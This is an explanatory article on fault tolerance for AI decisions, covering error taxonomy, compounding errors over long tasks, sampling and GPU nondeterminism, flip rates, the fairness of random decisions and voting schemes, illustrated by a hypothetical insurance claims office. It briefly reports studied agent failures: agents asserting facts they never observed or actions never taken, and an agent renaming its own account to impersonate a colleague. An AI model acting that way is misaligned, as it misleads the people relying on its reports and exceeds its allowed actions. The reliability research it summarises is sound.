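# Verifying AI decisions and correcting their errors: fault tolerance when a model is random or wrong

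## What fault tolerance means for automated decisions

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep delivering correct results when some of its parts fail. Engineers built it into computers as early as the 1950s, when the Czechoslovak machine SAPO did its calculations in triplicate and kept the majority result. Telephone exchanges and satellites later relied on the same idea.

Organisations now use AI models to pay or refuse claims, read scans, screen job applicants and operate live computer systems. Such a model will get some cases wrong, and its developers cannot list those cases in advance. Better training makes errors less frequent. Fault tolerance means catching the remaining wrong decisions before they take effect, limiting the damage from any that nobody catches, and correcting them afterwards.

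### Fault, error and failure

The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge the cause to be. In a claims office, a smudged invoice is a fault, an incorrect "refuse" in the claims database is an error, and the refusal letter is a failure. The commit is the moment a decision takes effect, such as when money leaves the account, a file is deleted, or a person receives a letter.

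Many errors never become failures. The wrong entry may sit in a field that nobody uses, or a clerk may overwrite it when the claimant sends a better copy of the invoice. Faults can also lie dormant. A fault in how a model interprets a rare policy clause does no harm until a claim depends on that clause.

What counts as a failure depends on where the system ends. Avižienis and colleagues treat a component's failure as a fault in the larger system. A company that sells only the model's output would count a wrong refusal as a failure, but for the office using that output, the refusal is an error that becomes a failure only when the letter goes out. The written specification can also be at fault. If the office's rules reject every claim filed after 30 days, and nobody who wrote them thought of claimants in hospital, a model that follows the rules will produce refusals the office regrets. Checking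 those refusals against the rules will not reveal the problem.

### Detection, masking and recovery

Detection establishes that an error is present. Recovery moves the system out of the wrong state, either back to an earlier state known to be good (rollback) or forward to a new state from which it can carry on. Masking works without any alarm, using redundancy to give the correct output even when one part is wrong. Avižienis and colleagues point out that masking can conceal a gradual loss of spare capacity. If one of three units fails, the system still gives correct answers, and nobody learns that it no longer has a spare. Practical designs therefore usually combine masking with detection.

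An old rule for sailors was to take one chronometer to sea or three, never two, and the same reasoning applies to automated decisions. Suppose an office runs two copies of a system on the same claim, and one outputs "pay" while the other outputs "refuse". The office knows that one of them is wrong and can hold the claim. But from the outputs alone it could only guess which one, so it needs more information to correct the error. If the office adds a third copy, and at most one of the three is wrong, the two that agree must be right and the office can use their answer.

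Voting among three copies depends on the copies failing independently. If two are wrong in the same way, they outvote the correct one, and if all three are, there is no disagreement to notice. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical copies for hardware because they assume its parts fail independently, but they call for separately designed versions to handle design faults that appear every time. They measure any such technique by its coverage, the probability that it works given that an error of the relevant kind has occurred. Coverage falls short when the mechanism has a defect or the designers were mistaken about which faults to expect.

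Detecting an error does little good without an effective response. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses and carries out one action after another. Something flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the wrong state. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and agents acted on it in only 7. The exact shares are uncertain because an LLM annotated the runs and the study did not measure agreement between human annotators. In runs where earlier researchers had marked the decisive mistake by hand, the LLM placed the origin of the problem within one step of that mistake 59 percent of the time.

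### One decision from input to appeal

A claim for 400 euros of water damage, for example, passes through input, model, check, commit and effect, and goes to appeal if the claimant objects.

The input can be wrong before the model receives it. A scanner may read 400 as 4,000, or a clerk may attach the claim to a neighbour's policy. In 10 of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task, so the agents that answered never received the real question.

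The model can also go wrong when the file is good. In the same study, the most common origin of failure was a wrong choice made with adequate information (40 runs). In 25 runs an agent asserted something it had never observed or done, and in 10 it misread or dropped an observation. In the water claim, the equivalent errors would be deciding that the policy excludes burst pipes when it covers them, citing a plumber's report that does not exist, and overlooking a real one.

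A verifier is anything that passes or stops a proposed decision, such as a rule, a test, another model or a person. It can pass a wrong decision (a false acceptance) or stop a right one (a false alarm). It can also check the wrong thing. For example, recalculating the repair bill won't catch an invented plumber's report. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 runs, caused by five kinds of fault, from invented facts to defective instructions.

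Some systems have no check on their output. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts coding assistants, whose output a person approves before it takes effect, with customer-service chatbots, whose output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable as a customer-service chatbot.

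The commit can fail even when the decision was right, for instance by sending the 400 euros twice. Conventional software guards against this with an identifier that lets the receiving system discard a repeated request. Wang and colleagues note that an LLM agent writes its request anew on every retry, so the second version may not match the first. A system can also commit without any decision having been made. In 25 of 58 runs of one agent system, a content filter cut off the coordinating agent and the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

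Restoring a system's memory or correcting its records does not undo every effect of a decision. In a simulated company, an agent that needed to question a colleague called Alex Turner renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account renamed. With the water claim, correcting the database does not retrieve money already sent.

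An appeal comes last and depends on somebody objecting. A claimant the office wrongly refused has much more reason to appeal than one it wrongly paid. If the office handles the appeal by running the same file through the same model, it may repeat the mistake.

### Chains of steps

Many automated tasks take tens or hundreds of steps, so small error rates accumulate. If each step is correct with probability $p$, errors are independent, and any single error makes the task fail, then a task of $t$ steps succeeds with probability $p^t$. With 99 percent accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37 percent of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

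Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length $H$ at which the chance of success has fallen to $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99 percent accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. Completing 100 steps 99 times out of 100 requires each step to be right about 99.99 percent of the time.

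The calculation matters only when a task needs every step to be right. An office that decides 100 unrelated claims at 99 percent accuracy also has a 37 percent chance of getting them all right, but each claimant needs only their own decision to be right. On average, one claimant gets a wrong decision.

If each step in a 100-step chain has a 1 percent chance of error but later steps fix nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage and the chain succeeds about 90 percent of the time. The success rate is about the same without repair if only ten of the steps are critical and the other 90 are harmless. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that both effects occur in long text from language models. Perhaps 5 to 10 percent of tokens (the fragments in which a model writes) are critical, and later text often corrects earlier errors. The paper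 draws on other researchers' findings and does not test its own error model on any benchmark. Tokens also differ greatly from the steps of a claims procedure, so the argument may not apply there.

Errors can also cause further errors, which makes 37 percent too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, adding one number from a supplied list at each turn. They then rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, although models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, reports a similar pattern for agents. One model succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks. From that rate, the chain formula predicts 33 percent success on tasks four times as long, but the model succeeded on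 only 22.2 percent. Yet the average over all ten models was slightly higher on very long tasks (52.1 percent) than on long ones (50.5 percent), which no formula of steady decay predicts.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. He has since withdrawn the idea and now thinks the risk probably declines as a task goes on, so that agents do better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a constant rate implies. But the risk may not decline within individual tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same declining curve. Suppose steps are 99.9 percent accurate in half of all tasks and 98.1 percent accurate in the other half, an average of 99 percent.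 Chains of 100 steps then succeed 90 percent of the time in the easy half and 15 percent in the hard half. The overall success rate is 53 percent, well above the 37 percent expected if every step were 99 percent accurate, even though no errors are corrected. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems the right way to treat the 37 percent figure.

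### What one accuracy figure leaves out

Zhao's solution is to run the same task more than once. A random error may disappear when the same system processes the same case again, while a repeatable error comes back every time, a difference that accuracy does not capture. Avižienis and colleagues similarly distinguish "solid" faults, which engineers can trigger at will, from "elusive" ones, which they cannot.

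Two models that each decide 100 claims with 90 percent accuracy can differ in whether their errors repeat. Suppose Model A is wrong on the same 10 claims in every run, while Model B has a 10 percent chance of being wrong on any claim in each run. If the wrongly decided claims are run again, A gets them all wrong again, but B gets 90 percent of them right on average. Rabanser and colleagues use a consistency score that distinguishes the two. For each task, they take the share of successful runs $\hat{p}$ and compute $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, then average over tasks. Given enough runs, A scores 1 and B scores 0.64.

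Real systems mix both kinds of error. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task, switching off deliberate randomness where possible, and found low consistency throughout. On another set of tasks, from the evaluation organisation METR, Nguyen and Fithian (cited by Zhao) found that repeated runs of one AI on one task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. The expected figure would be about 60 percent if runs were independent.

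Accuracy is an equally poor measure of a verifier. Suppose two verifiers inspect the same 100 decisions, 10 of which are wrong. The first passes everything, making 10 false acceptances. The second stops 8 of the wrong decisions and 8 of the right ones, making 2 false acceptances and 8 false alarms. Both are 90 percent accurate, but the first is worthless, while the second removes most of the errors and leaves someone 16 decisions to recheck.

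### A claims office with 1,000 claims a day

A hypothetical insurance office illustrates how these quantities combine. It pays or refuses 1,000 claims a day based on one model's output, and every claim has one correct answer. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Claims per day | How the model does | Wrong decisions on an average day |
|---|---|---|
| 870 | right in every run | 0 |
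| 100 | wrong in 20 percent of runs | 20 (random) |
| 30 | wrong in every run | 30 (repeatable) |
| 1,000 | 95 percent accurate overall | 50 |

With no check before the commit, all 50 errors become failures. If the office ran the same day's claims again, about 20 of the 100 unstable ones would come out wrong, though mostly not the same 20. The other 30 errors would affect the same people. Removing every random error but none of the others would raise the office's accuracy from 95 to 97 percent.

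## Random variation in AI outputs

The claims office's 20 random errors a day come from a model that can output "pay" the first time it processes a file and "refuse" the second. Since the file hasn't changed, the difference must come from how the software and hardware process it.

### Why one file can produce two decisions

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every candidate token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

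$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities, a step called sampling. $T$ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours the top candidate. If a model gives "pay" 60 percent and "refuse" 40 percent at temperature 1, two runs will disagree 48 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and at 0.1 it becomes 98 to 2. At temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest score, without a random draw.

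When a model decides an insurance claim, the random choice of words that determines the outcome may come well before the word "pay" or "refuse". Many models write out their reasoning first, and a model that happens to open with "The policy excludes flood damage" will probably go on to refuse the claim.

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should make its answers repeatable, because computers round. They store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits, and round after every addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, for example, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, so adding 4 twice still leaves 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September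 2025, describes an experiment that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and produced 102 different totals.

For ordinary use of a language model, Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that the order changes because the many cores working at once in a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable sequence. When its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

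They blame batch size instead. A server processes requests from many customers together in batches. When a batch is small, the software may split one long sum across several cores to keep them all busy, but when it is large, each core can handle whole sums. The number of other requests therefore affects the order of the additions and the last digits of the scores. The same batch would produce the same result again, but customers cannot see or control what else is in the batch, so the variation looks random to them.

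The last digits make no difference for most tokens, because one candidate is far ahead, but they matter when two candidates are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several GPUs, models and batch sizes. It found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant variation for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so outputs that differ in wording don't necessarily contradict each other.

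The lab then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved one kernel.

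A later implementation cut the average slowdown to about 34 percent, according to *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* by LMSYS, the research organisation behind the SGLang serving software. The implementation also lets users fix the seed, a number that determines the random draws, so that runs repeat exactly even above temperature 0. LMSYS still recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Even in this mode, a different GPU or software version can change the results.

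A provider can also change the model itself. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) used models on Amazon's cloud service to remove identifying details from hospital notes. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, they warn that the service can update a model without changing its identifier. If a claim gets a different result on Friday than on Monday, the office cannot tell from that claim alone whether the cause is ordinary variation or a new model. The cause matters because a new model may make the same error every time. Rerunning a fixed set of old claims would help, since an update may change more of the results than ordinary variation does.

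Finally, a processor can get a calculation wrong without crashing or raising an alert, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., Meta, 2021) describes a processor core that computed the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$ as 0 instead of 156. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., Google, 2021) reports a few defective cores per several thousand machines. A defective core may repeat its mistake, but successive requests often go to different machines, so the office would see an error that comes and goes. Both papers concern general-purpose processors, and the rates may differ for the chips that run language models. Temperature 0 and batch-invariant kernels don't prevent these errors, because both depend on the chip doing arithmetic correctly.

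### The claims office's flip rate

The flip rate is the share of cases on which two runs of the same system on the same input reach different decisions. If a system decides a claim wrongly with probability $p$ in each run, independently, two runs disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

The model gets each of the office's 100 unstable claims wrong in 20 percent of runs, so two runs disagree on any one of them with probability $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, and on 32 of them on average. Two runs never disagree on the other 900 claims. The office's flip rate is therefore 32 in 1,000, or 3.2 percent.

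The second run is wrong in half of the 32 disagreements, so it exposes only 16 of the first run's 50 errors. Of the other 34, 30 are repeatable and 4 are random errors that happened to occur twice. Voting over more runs can reduce the random errors but not the repeatable ones.

The flip rate also does not determine how many random errors there are. If the model decided 64 of the office's claims by a fair coin toss, two runs would again disagree on 32 on average, but each run would contain an average of 32 random errors instead of 20.

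Researchers use "flip rate" for different quantities, so published figures are not always comparable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses it for the share of runs that differ from the majority decision. By that measure, the office's rate would be 2.0 percent.

### How much real systems vary

Open-ended tasks leave a lot of room for variation. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a model to divide Italian tax judgments into separate legal issues and list the laws and cases that mattered to each. They ran it twice on the same 50 judgments, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed both times. In 20 of the judgments, at least one issue appeared in only one run. The first run produced 78 issues and the second 83, with 63 in common. The overlap was 78 percent by F1 score (twice the number of shared items divided by the combined length of the two lists).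 For citations within the shared issues, it was 73 percent.

Two human experts worked separately on 20 of the judgments, and their answers overlapped by 88 percent on issues and 97 percent on citations. The model's answers overlapped less from one run to the next. The finished product is probably more consistent than this comparison suggests, because Piccioli and colleagues compared the runs before applying a filter that removes invented citations.

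Systems that choose among a few fixed options can be much more stable. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) sent 50 comparisons twice to each of five "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Four never changed a verdict, and the fifth gave the same verdict in 96 percent of the 47 comparisons that went through twice.

Fifty cases are too few to rule out a flip rate of several percent. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested an earlier version of Jev, one of the four stable models, on 1,000 consumer complaints about financial companies. For each complaint, the model chose no action, a non-monetary remedy or money. When Priest submitted the same texts again, the chosen remedy changed in 2.5 percent of cases. At that rate, 50 comparisons would show one or two changes on average, and often none.

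Model judges, which compare two answers and pick the better one, are a common kind of verifier. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four of them ten times on the same comparisons at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 percent. All four ran on one cloud platform, so the experiment cannot separate differences between the models from differences in how the platform serves them.

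The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of 4.9 percent on the same benchmark. Among comparisons where the verdict ever changed, the rate was about 40 percent, which implies that the verdict changed at least once in roughly one comparison in eight. Disagreement at the claims office was similarly concentrated, with all of it coming from a tenth of the claims.

Yagubyan measured how temperature affects this variation, using two OpenAI models as judges on 29 pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3 percent of one judge's verdicts and 13.9 percent of the other's differed from the majority. At temperature 0, the judges were more consistent but still varied. Some of the variation at temperature 1 may come from the order of the answers rather than chance, because Yagubyan shuffled the order between runs and one judge tended to favour whichever answer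 came first.

Totals can stay constant while individual decisions change. In Ayyagari's experiment, the same models took the top places in Gemini's ranking in all ten runs, because verdicts that flipped in opposite directions largely cancelled out. That is good enough for a developer who only wants the ranking, but not for a claimant, who gets a single decision with no others to offset an error.

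The same caution applies to the small variation that Palacios and colleagues found when they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to remove patient identifiers from 100 notes. Five runs produced an average F1 score of 0.918, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The F1 score combines how many identifiers the model removed with how much it removed unnecessarily. Runs with similar scores could still miss different identifiers, which matters to a patient whose name stays in a note.

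Adding a second model made the results less stable. On ten notes, a single pass by Sonnet had a standard deviation of 0.002. This rose to 0.018 when Claude Opus 4.8 checked Sonnet's work and restored details it judged harmless. The number of apparently unnecessary removals ranged from 116 to 327 across runs. Palacios and colleagues partly attribute this variation to being unable to switch off sampling, because Opus 4.8 does not accept a temperature setting on that service.

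### When the wording changes

Two claimants with the same burst pipe will describe it differently. If only one is paid, the cause may be the difference in wording. This is not random variation, because the model received different inputs.

Priest measured how much outputs vary when a text is repeated and when it is reworded. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that varied the writer's apparent age, education, income and location, with instructions to preserve every fact. Submitting an identical text twice to Jev shifted its probabilities by 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. When the two models rewrote a complaint in the same style, Jev's probabilities for the two versions differed by 0.091, more than four times as much.

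The decisions changed too. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 3.8 percent of the time from GPT-4o-mini, 6.3 percent from GPT-5-mini and about 3 percent from Jev. These figures include some random variation, since the system decided each version separately. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to only 8.6 percent of the rewritten complaints, so when one version won money, another version of the same complaint had about a 22 percent chance of getting none ($1.9 / 8.6$, because each version is the one denied money in half of the 3.8 percent).

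Factual changes introduced by the rewrites explain little of the effect. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites and flagged material changes in 3.3 and 11.7 percent of them. After Priest excluded the flagged rewrites, GPT-4o-mini's decisions still disagreed 94 percent as often as before. Adding a documented bank error with a financial loss had a much larger effect on all three systems than any difference in style.

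Three properties are easy to confuse. A system is repeatable if it makes the same decision whenever it receives the same input. It is robust to wording if rephrasing the same facts changes its decisions no more often than rerunning it on the same wording would. A decision is correct if it is the one the facts and rules require.

Suppose the office's policy covers burst pipes, but a simple program refuses every claim containing "flood". It will refuse the claim "the burst pipe flooded my kitchen" every time. This refusal is repeatable but wrong, and the program would have paid if the claimant had left out one word. A program that ignores the file and refuses 90 percent of claims at random is robust to wording, but it is not repeatable and is usually wrong on valid claims.

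A single decision can also be correct when the system is neither repeatable nor robust. One of the office's unstable claims may get the right payment today, although the model would have refused it in one run out of five and might refuse it more often if it were worded differently. But a system that is right in every run and under every wording must also be repeatable and robust, provided each claim has one correct answer.

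In Subramanian's study, the decision model pplx-decider returned exactly the same probabilities in all 50 repeated comparisons, but it was wrong about 19 percent of the time on the benchmark from which those comparisons came. Swapping the order of the two answers, which should make no difference, changed between 7.7 and 12.9 percent of verdicts even for the strongest models in the study.

### Is a random decision unfair?

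Many people would object to a refusal that depended on how busy a server was, even if they could not say whether the refusal was right. One way to set out the objection is as follows:

1. Claims that are alike in every relevant respect should receive the same decision.
2. A system with a flip rate above zero can reach different decisions on identical files.
3. What separates those decisions, such as a random draw or the load on a server, has no bearing on what either claimant is owed.
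4. Therefore the system sometimes treats like cases differently, and that is unfair to the claimant who loses by it.

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) uses the second premise to argue against language models in a system that recommends actions for students. It points out that any flip rate above zero means two students with identical profiles can receive different advice. It proposes a model that always performs the same calculation on the same profile, and so cannot flip.

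The measurements above support the second premise, and the third is hard to dispute. The first premise matters less than it seems to when a claim has a correct answer. If the office refuses someone's valid claim for 400 euros, that person loses money they were owed, and they would have the same complaint if the office had refused every similar claim. The 30 people a day affected by the office's repeatable errors are no better off than the 20 affected by its random errors. The premise matters most for close calls, where a reasonable assessor could decide either way and a claimant can ask only for consistency.

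But a deterministic system may decide those close calls just as arbitrarily. If the office fixes the random seed, its flip rate drops to zero, but a claim that could have gone either way now always gets the result that seed produces. Another seed would have given a different result, and nobody had a reason to prefer one seed to the other. Even with a fixed seed, two claimants who describe the same damage in different words can get different results. They are alike in every relevant respect, so the first premise applies to them too.

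The choice of model raises the same problem. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when several models are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Two models that are each wrong on 50 of the office's 1,000 claims could disagree on as many as 100 of them. If the office picks one of the two on accuracy alone, it can't give those claimants a reason for its decisions. Priest also cites research in which a model's outputs varied enough after retraining to make some individual decisions effectively arbitrary.

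Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision is not usually morally wrong on its own. They are concerned about scale, because if many institutions use the same algorithm, or algorithms built on the same data, they may all reject the same person for no good reason.

Suppose 100 people apply to five insurers, and each insurer wrongly rejects 20 percent of them. If all five use the same deterministic model, they reject the same 20 people. If the rejections are random and independent, about 67 people are rejected at least once, but the chance that any given person is rejected by all five is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. Either way, the insurers make 100 wrong rejections. Most people would rather be refused once and insured elsewhere than risk having no insurance, which is a reason to favour randomness.

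This reply refutes the idea that determinism makes close calls fair. Determinism still has practical advantages, because an investigator can reproduce an error and the office can correct it for everyone at once. The reply also applies mainly where people can go elsewhere. A claimant can claim from only one insurer, so randomness at other companies doesn't help.

Lotteries provide a further defence of randomness. In *Fairness*, Broome (1990) considers indivisible goods that are too scarce for everyone with a claim to them. If several people have equal or nearly equal claims, giving the good to one leaves the others' claims unmet. A lottery at least gives each person a chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the good. On this view, treating like cases alike can mean giving them the same chance and letting the outcomes differ, so the first premise is too strong.

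Insurance claims do not fit this defence. Paying one valid claim does not normally prevent the office from paying another, so it has no scarce good to share out. A model's random variation also does not give people equal chances. One claimant may face a 5 percent risk of refusal and another a 40 percent risk because they phrased their letters differently. Someone with the time and confidence to resubmit a refused claim also gets another chance. If one of the office's unstable claims is valid, resubmitting it once after a refusal cuts the chance of ending up with nothing from 20 percent to 4 percent.

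Job screening is better suited to a lottery. An employer with 50 similarly qualified applicants and five interview slots has too few places for people with nearly equal claims to them. If a model ranks the 50, small differences in wording may determine much of the order. The employer could instead use the model only to decide who is qualified, tell applicants that it will draw lots among those who are, and give each of the 50 the same one-in-ten chance. Relying on the model's own variation would not provide the equal chances or the openness that make a lottery defensible.

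## Repeating a decision and taking a vote

When an error changes from run to run, an organisation can often remove it by running the case several times and keeping the most common answer. Engineers call the three-copy version, which the SAPO computer used, triple modular redundancy. A small circuit called a voter passes on whatever result at least two of the three units produce. If each unit is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

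$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term is the probability that all three units are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. If each unit is right 99 percent of the time, the majority is right 99.97 percent of the time. The voter can also fail, so engineers sometimes triplicate it too.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785, in a study of majority decisions. His jury theorem concerns an odd number $n$ of voters who choose between two options, one of them correct. If each voter is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

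$$P_n = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

When $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises towards 1 as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time with three voters, 75 percent with 11 and about 98 percent with 101. When $p$ is below one half, $P_n$ falls towards 0 as the number of voters grows. If each of 101 voters is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time.

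The theorem therefore has two conditions: each vote must be more likely right than wrong, and the votes must err independently.

### Voting at the claims office

The claims office's model is 95 percent accurate. A majority of three runs is wrong on about 40 claims in 1,000, but the office would expect about 7 if it put that accuracy figure into the formula.

On each of the 100 unstable claims, a single run is right 80 percent of the time and a majority of three is right 89.6 percent of the time, so voting cuts the random errors from 20 a day to about 10. On the 30 claims that the model always gets wrong, all three votes are wrong, so voting does not help. The first condition fails on these 30 claims, which cannot be seen from the average of 95 percent.

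The second condition also fails if the office looks at all its claims together. Independent errors at a rate of 5 percent would coincide on 2 or 3 claims in 1,000, but two runs of this model are both wrong on 34. Even if the draws within each run are independent, the errors coincide because they are concentrated on the same 130 claims.

The office could also repeat decisions to choose which claims a person should review. If it runs every claim twice and a perfect reviewer settles the 32 disagreements, 34 errors remain.

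| Procedure | Model runs per day | Claims reviewed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Majority of three | 2,032 | 0 | 40 |
| Two runs, disagreements referred | 2,000 | 32 | 34 |
| Three runs, any disagreement referred | 2,968 | 48 | 31 |

A majority of three takes only 2,032 runs because the office needs a third run only when the first two disagree. Each additional vote would help less. A majority of nine would leave about 2 random errors, but no number of votes could bring the total below 30 errors.

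The office could use a voting rule other than a simple majority. A $k$-of-$n$ rule accepts a decision when at least $k$ of $n$ voters approve it, so a majority of three is a 2-of-3 rule. If the office considers wrongful refusals worse than wrongful payments, it could refuse a claim only when all three runs agree to refuse it. The chance of wrongly refusing a valid but unstable claim would then fall from 20 to 0.8 percent, but the chance of wrongly paying an unstable claim that ought to be refused would rise from 20 to 49 percent.

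Whatever the voting rule, the vote has to come before the commit, because a claim can be decided three times without harm as long as it is paid only once.

### When most of the votes are wrong

Language models made voting easy, because one model can supply any number of votes. In 2022 a team at Google led by Xuezhi Wang introduced self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning for the same question and keeps the most common final answer, however it was reached. It raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by as much as 17.9 percentage points. The method needs a temperature above 0. If the office fixed the random seed to make its decisions repeatable, three runs would all produce the same vote.

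With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, provided no single wrong answer gets more. The vote's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how the wrong votes are spread. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives an example in which each call to a model returns the right answer 30 percent of the time, a wrong answer 60 percent of the time and no answer 10 percent of the time. A vote over 16 calls is right 7.4 percent of the time if there is only one wrong answer, and 88.7 percent of the time if the wrong votes are spread evenly over 32 answers. A choice between "pay" and "refuse" can't benefit from this effect, because every wrong vote goes to the same answer.

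*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy. Two small models answered 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with 64 samples per question, and the study compared a vote over all 64 with a single sample. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for one model and 65.7 percent for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent, because the gains on some questions tended to be larger than the losses on others. On the worst-affected question, the chance of a right answer fell by 47 percentage points.

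These models were wrong most of the time to begin with, so the percentages would not carry over to the claims office, but the mechanism would. If a model is right on a claim in 30 percent of runs, a single run gives the claimant a 30 percent chance of a right decision, and a vote over many runs reduces that chance to nearly zero.

Strong agreement among the samples was not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5 percent of the time for one model and 28.6 percent for the other. Bahuguna could not explain why agreement predicted correctness so poorly.

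Stronger models have the same problem on a smaller share of cases. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked models whether an AI output met a stated requirement and compared the verdicts with human labels. Voting helped overall, with diminishing returns. But one judge model was usually wrong on about a fifth of the requirements, and its accuracy on those fell from 10.5 percent with one vote to zero with nine. The jury theorem predicts this fall, but the zero is probably an artefact, since the study seems to have used the same nine verdicts to pick out these requirements.

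### Voting until one answer is ahead

A fixed number of votes wastes effort on easy cases and may be too few for hard ones. Under the first-to-ahead-by-k rule, sampling instead continues until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. This resembles Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s, in which an inspector keeps drawing items until the evidence is strong enough to stop.

Suppose there is one right answer, which each vote picks with probability $p$, and one wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins after $w$ wrong votes. The sequence contains $w+k$ right votes, so its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now swap every vote for its opposite. The wrong answer wins instead, and the probability is $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. Dividing one by the other gives

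$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$$

The ratio does not depend on $w$, so it is the same for every such pair of sequences and therefore gives the overall odds that the right answer wins. Turning the odds into a probability gives

$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

On one of the office's unstable claims, where $p = 0.8$, a lead of two votes gives odds of 16 to 1. About 6 random errors a day would remain, roughly as many as with a majority of five. The office would need about 2,100 runs a day, versus about 3,060 for a majority of five that stops as soon as one answer has three votes.

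The rule becomes more valuable in a long chain where every step must be right. Suppose the chain has $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, steps, and a single vote is right 99 percent of the time. With $k = 3$, the odds of a correct decision at each step are $99^3$, or about 970,000, to 1, so there is slightly more than one wrong step per chain on average, and the chain succeeds about 34 percent of the time. With $k = 4$, the odds are about 96 million to 1, and the chain succeeds about 99 percent of the time.

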